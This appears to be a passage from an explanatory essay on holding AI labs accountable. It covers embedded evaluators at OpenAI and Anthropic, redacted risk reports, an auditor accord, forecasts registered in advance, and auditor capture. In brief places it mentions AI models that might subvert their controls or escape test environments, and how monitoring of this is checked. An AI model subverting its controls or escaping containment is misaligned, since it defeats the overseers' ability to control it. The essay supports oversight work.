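OpenAI has admitted outside evaluators as promised, but its terms so far fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo's team may freely talk to, and if anybody else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Slack access would let evaluators see what staff tell one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it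 expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's team also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can at least tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Transluce can't publish about internal models, which is a bigger gap because a lab's strongest model is often one it hasn't released. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public.

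METR's first big assessment at Anthropic shows what the public can gain from embedded evaluators. In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a statement that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The threshold of two matters because doubling the pace of AI progress is part of one test in Anthropic's scaling policy for whether a model counts as "highly capable". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

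Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), conceded in a letter to the committee that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

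METR's earlier review of Anthropic's misalignment risks had the opposite problem, since the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing, though it could have vetoed the whole review. Evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets, so their conclusions are better informed, but outsiders may find them harder to check. Anthropic's reason for redacting the later review is also hard to dismiss, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could speed up the race. One compromise would be to show the redacted evidence to a second group of evaluators, or to a government body that can keep secrets.

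### The accord's auditors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that companies pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four agreements fulfil that pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this may well be true, but notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's stronger promise.

On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. That would extend outside checks to companies that have made no deals like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired no auditor could displease the President but wouldn't be fined. The auditors are meant to check companies' internal controls, but the minimum standards for those controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after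 the hiring deadline.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because labs don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers first state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to confirm or disprove. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that no model has tried to subvert its controls during internal use.

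### Forecasts registered in advance

A law against false statements can't do much about forecasts, because an honest forecaster is often wrong. Labs could make their leaders' forecasts accountable by registering them with an outside body. Each would need a date, a probability and a named judge. Every lab should answer the same questions each January, so that leaders couldn't pick only flattering ones. The list might include:

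- the range in which the lab's annualised revenue will fall at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of being right
- the chance that one of the lab's agents will break into an outsider's computers
- the chance that beginners using the lab's best model will do at least twice as well in a particular biology trial as beginners using only the internet
- the chance that unemployment among recent graduates will pass a stated level within two years

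Forecasts of revenue and harm belong on the same list so that readers can compare the errors. A leader who overestimates both is probably just too optimistic about AI. If a leader forecasts revenue accurately and exaggerates only the dangers, critics who think the warnings are marketing would have better evidence than they have now.

The Brier score, where lower is better, suits this purpose because forecasters get the best score, on average, by stating what they believe. Suppose a lab thinks it has a 50% chance of finishing each of 20 safety projects on time, and it finishes ten. If it said 50% for each, its score is 0.25. If it said 80% to look diligent, it gets 0.04 for each project it finished and 0.64 for each it didn't, which averages 0.34. Some leaders might still overstate their chances to get a good headline, even if it means a bad score the next year.

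Commercial secrecy needn't prevent this. A lab could put a forecast and some random characters through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can realistically turn back into the text. It would publish the code at once, and the forecast and random characters a year later, so that anybody could check that they produce the same code. The lab would have to reveal every forecast it had hashed, because otherwise it could hash a hundred and publish only the successes.

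Parts of this exist already. Many listed companies tell investors what revenue they expect next quarter, and their share prices fall if they miss it. The goals Anthropic set itself last winter come from a safety roadmap that includes dates, though Mowshowitz notes that the company can change the roadmap at any time. If Anthropic added a probability to each goal and an outsider kept a copy of the original wording, readers could measure how well the company predicts its own safety work.

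Forecasts of harm are riskier for a company. If a lab put the chance of its agents hacking somebody at 10% and it happened, the victim's lawyers could use the forecast as evidence. In 1995 Congress gave listed companies some protection from investors' lawsuits over honest forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they include proper warnings. The protection doesn't cover forecasts in the documents for an initial public offering. Similar protection for registered forecasts of harm would make labs more willing to take part, but it shouldn't excuse them from dealing with the dangers they had foreseen.

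### How the checks could fail

The same fear of lawsuits can make companies say less about safety. A firm that risks a fine for a misleading statement can protect itself by replacing "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing", or by saying nothing. Anthropic may have had this in mind when it wrote its separate compliance framework. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring specific facts that a company can't state vaguely, such as how many times agents left a test environment. The company might then look less hard for escapes, so somebody would also have to check its monitoring.

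Evaluators depend on the labs for access, and some have other ties to them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR is understaffed and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

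These are serious objections, but METR hasn't behaved like a captive auditor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Commercial evaluators may find it harder to be so blunt. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares, but one of its evaluators is the consultancy Accenture. The two companies formed a business group in 2025 to sell services based on Claude.

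An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the rules for a random half of the factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then became far less likely to report that a factory met the limit when it didn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

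Governments could copy this by charging every frontier lab a fee, choosing the evaluators themselves and having a second team repeat some of the work. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But few organisations can do this work, so random selection would often pick the same ones. Repeating AI tests is also harder than repeating smoke measurements. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators use inconsistent methods, that repeating a test may require a copy of the model's weights, and that the software around a model can change its capabilities.
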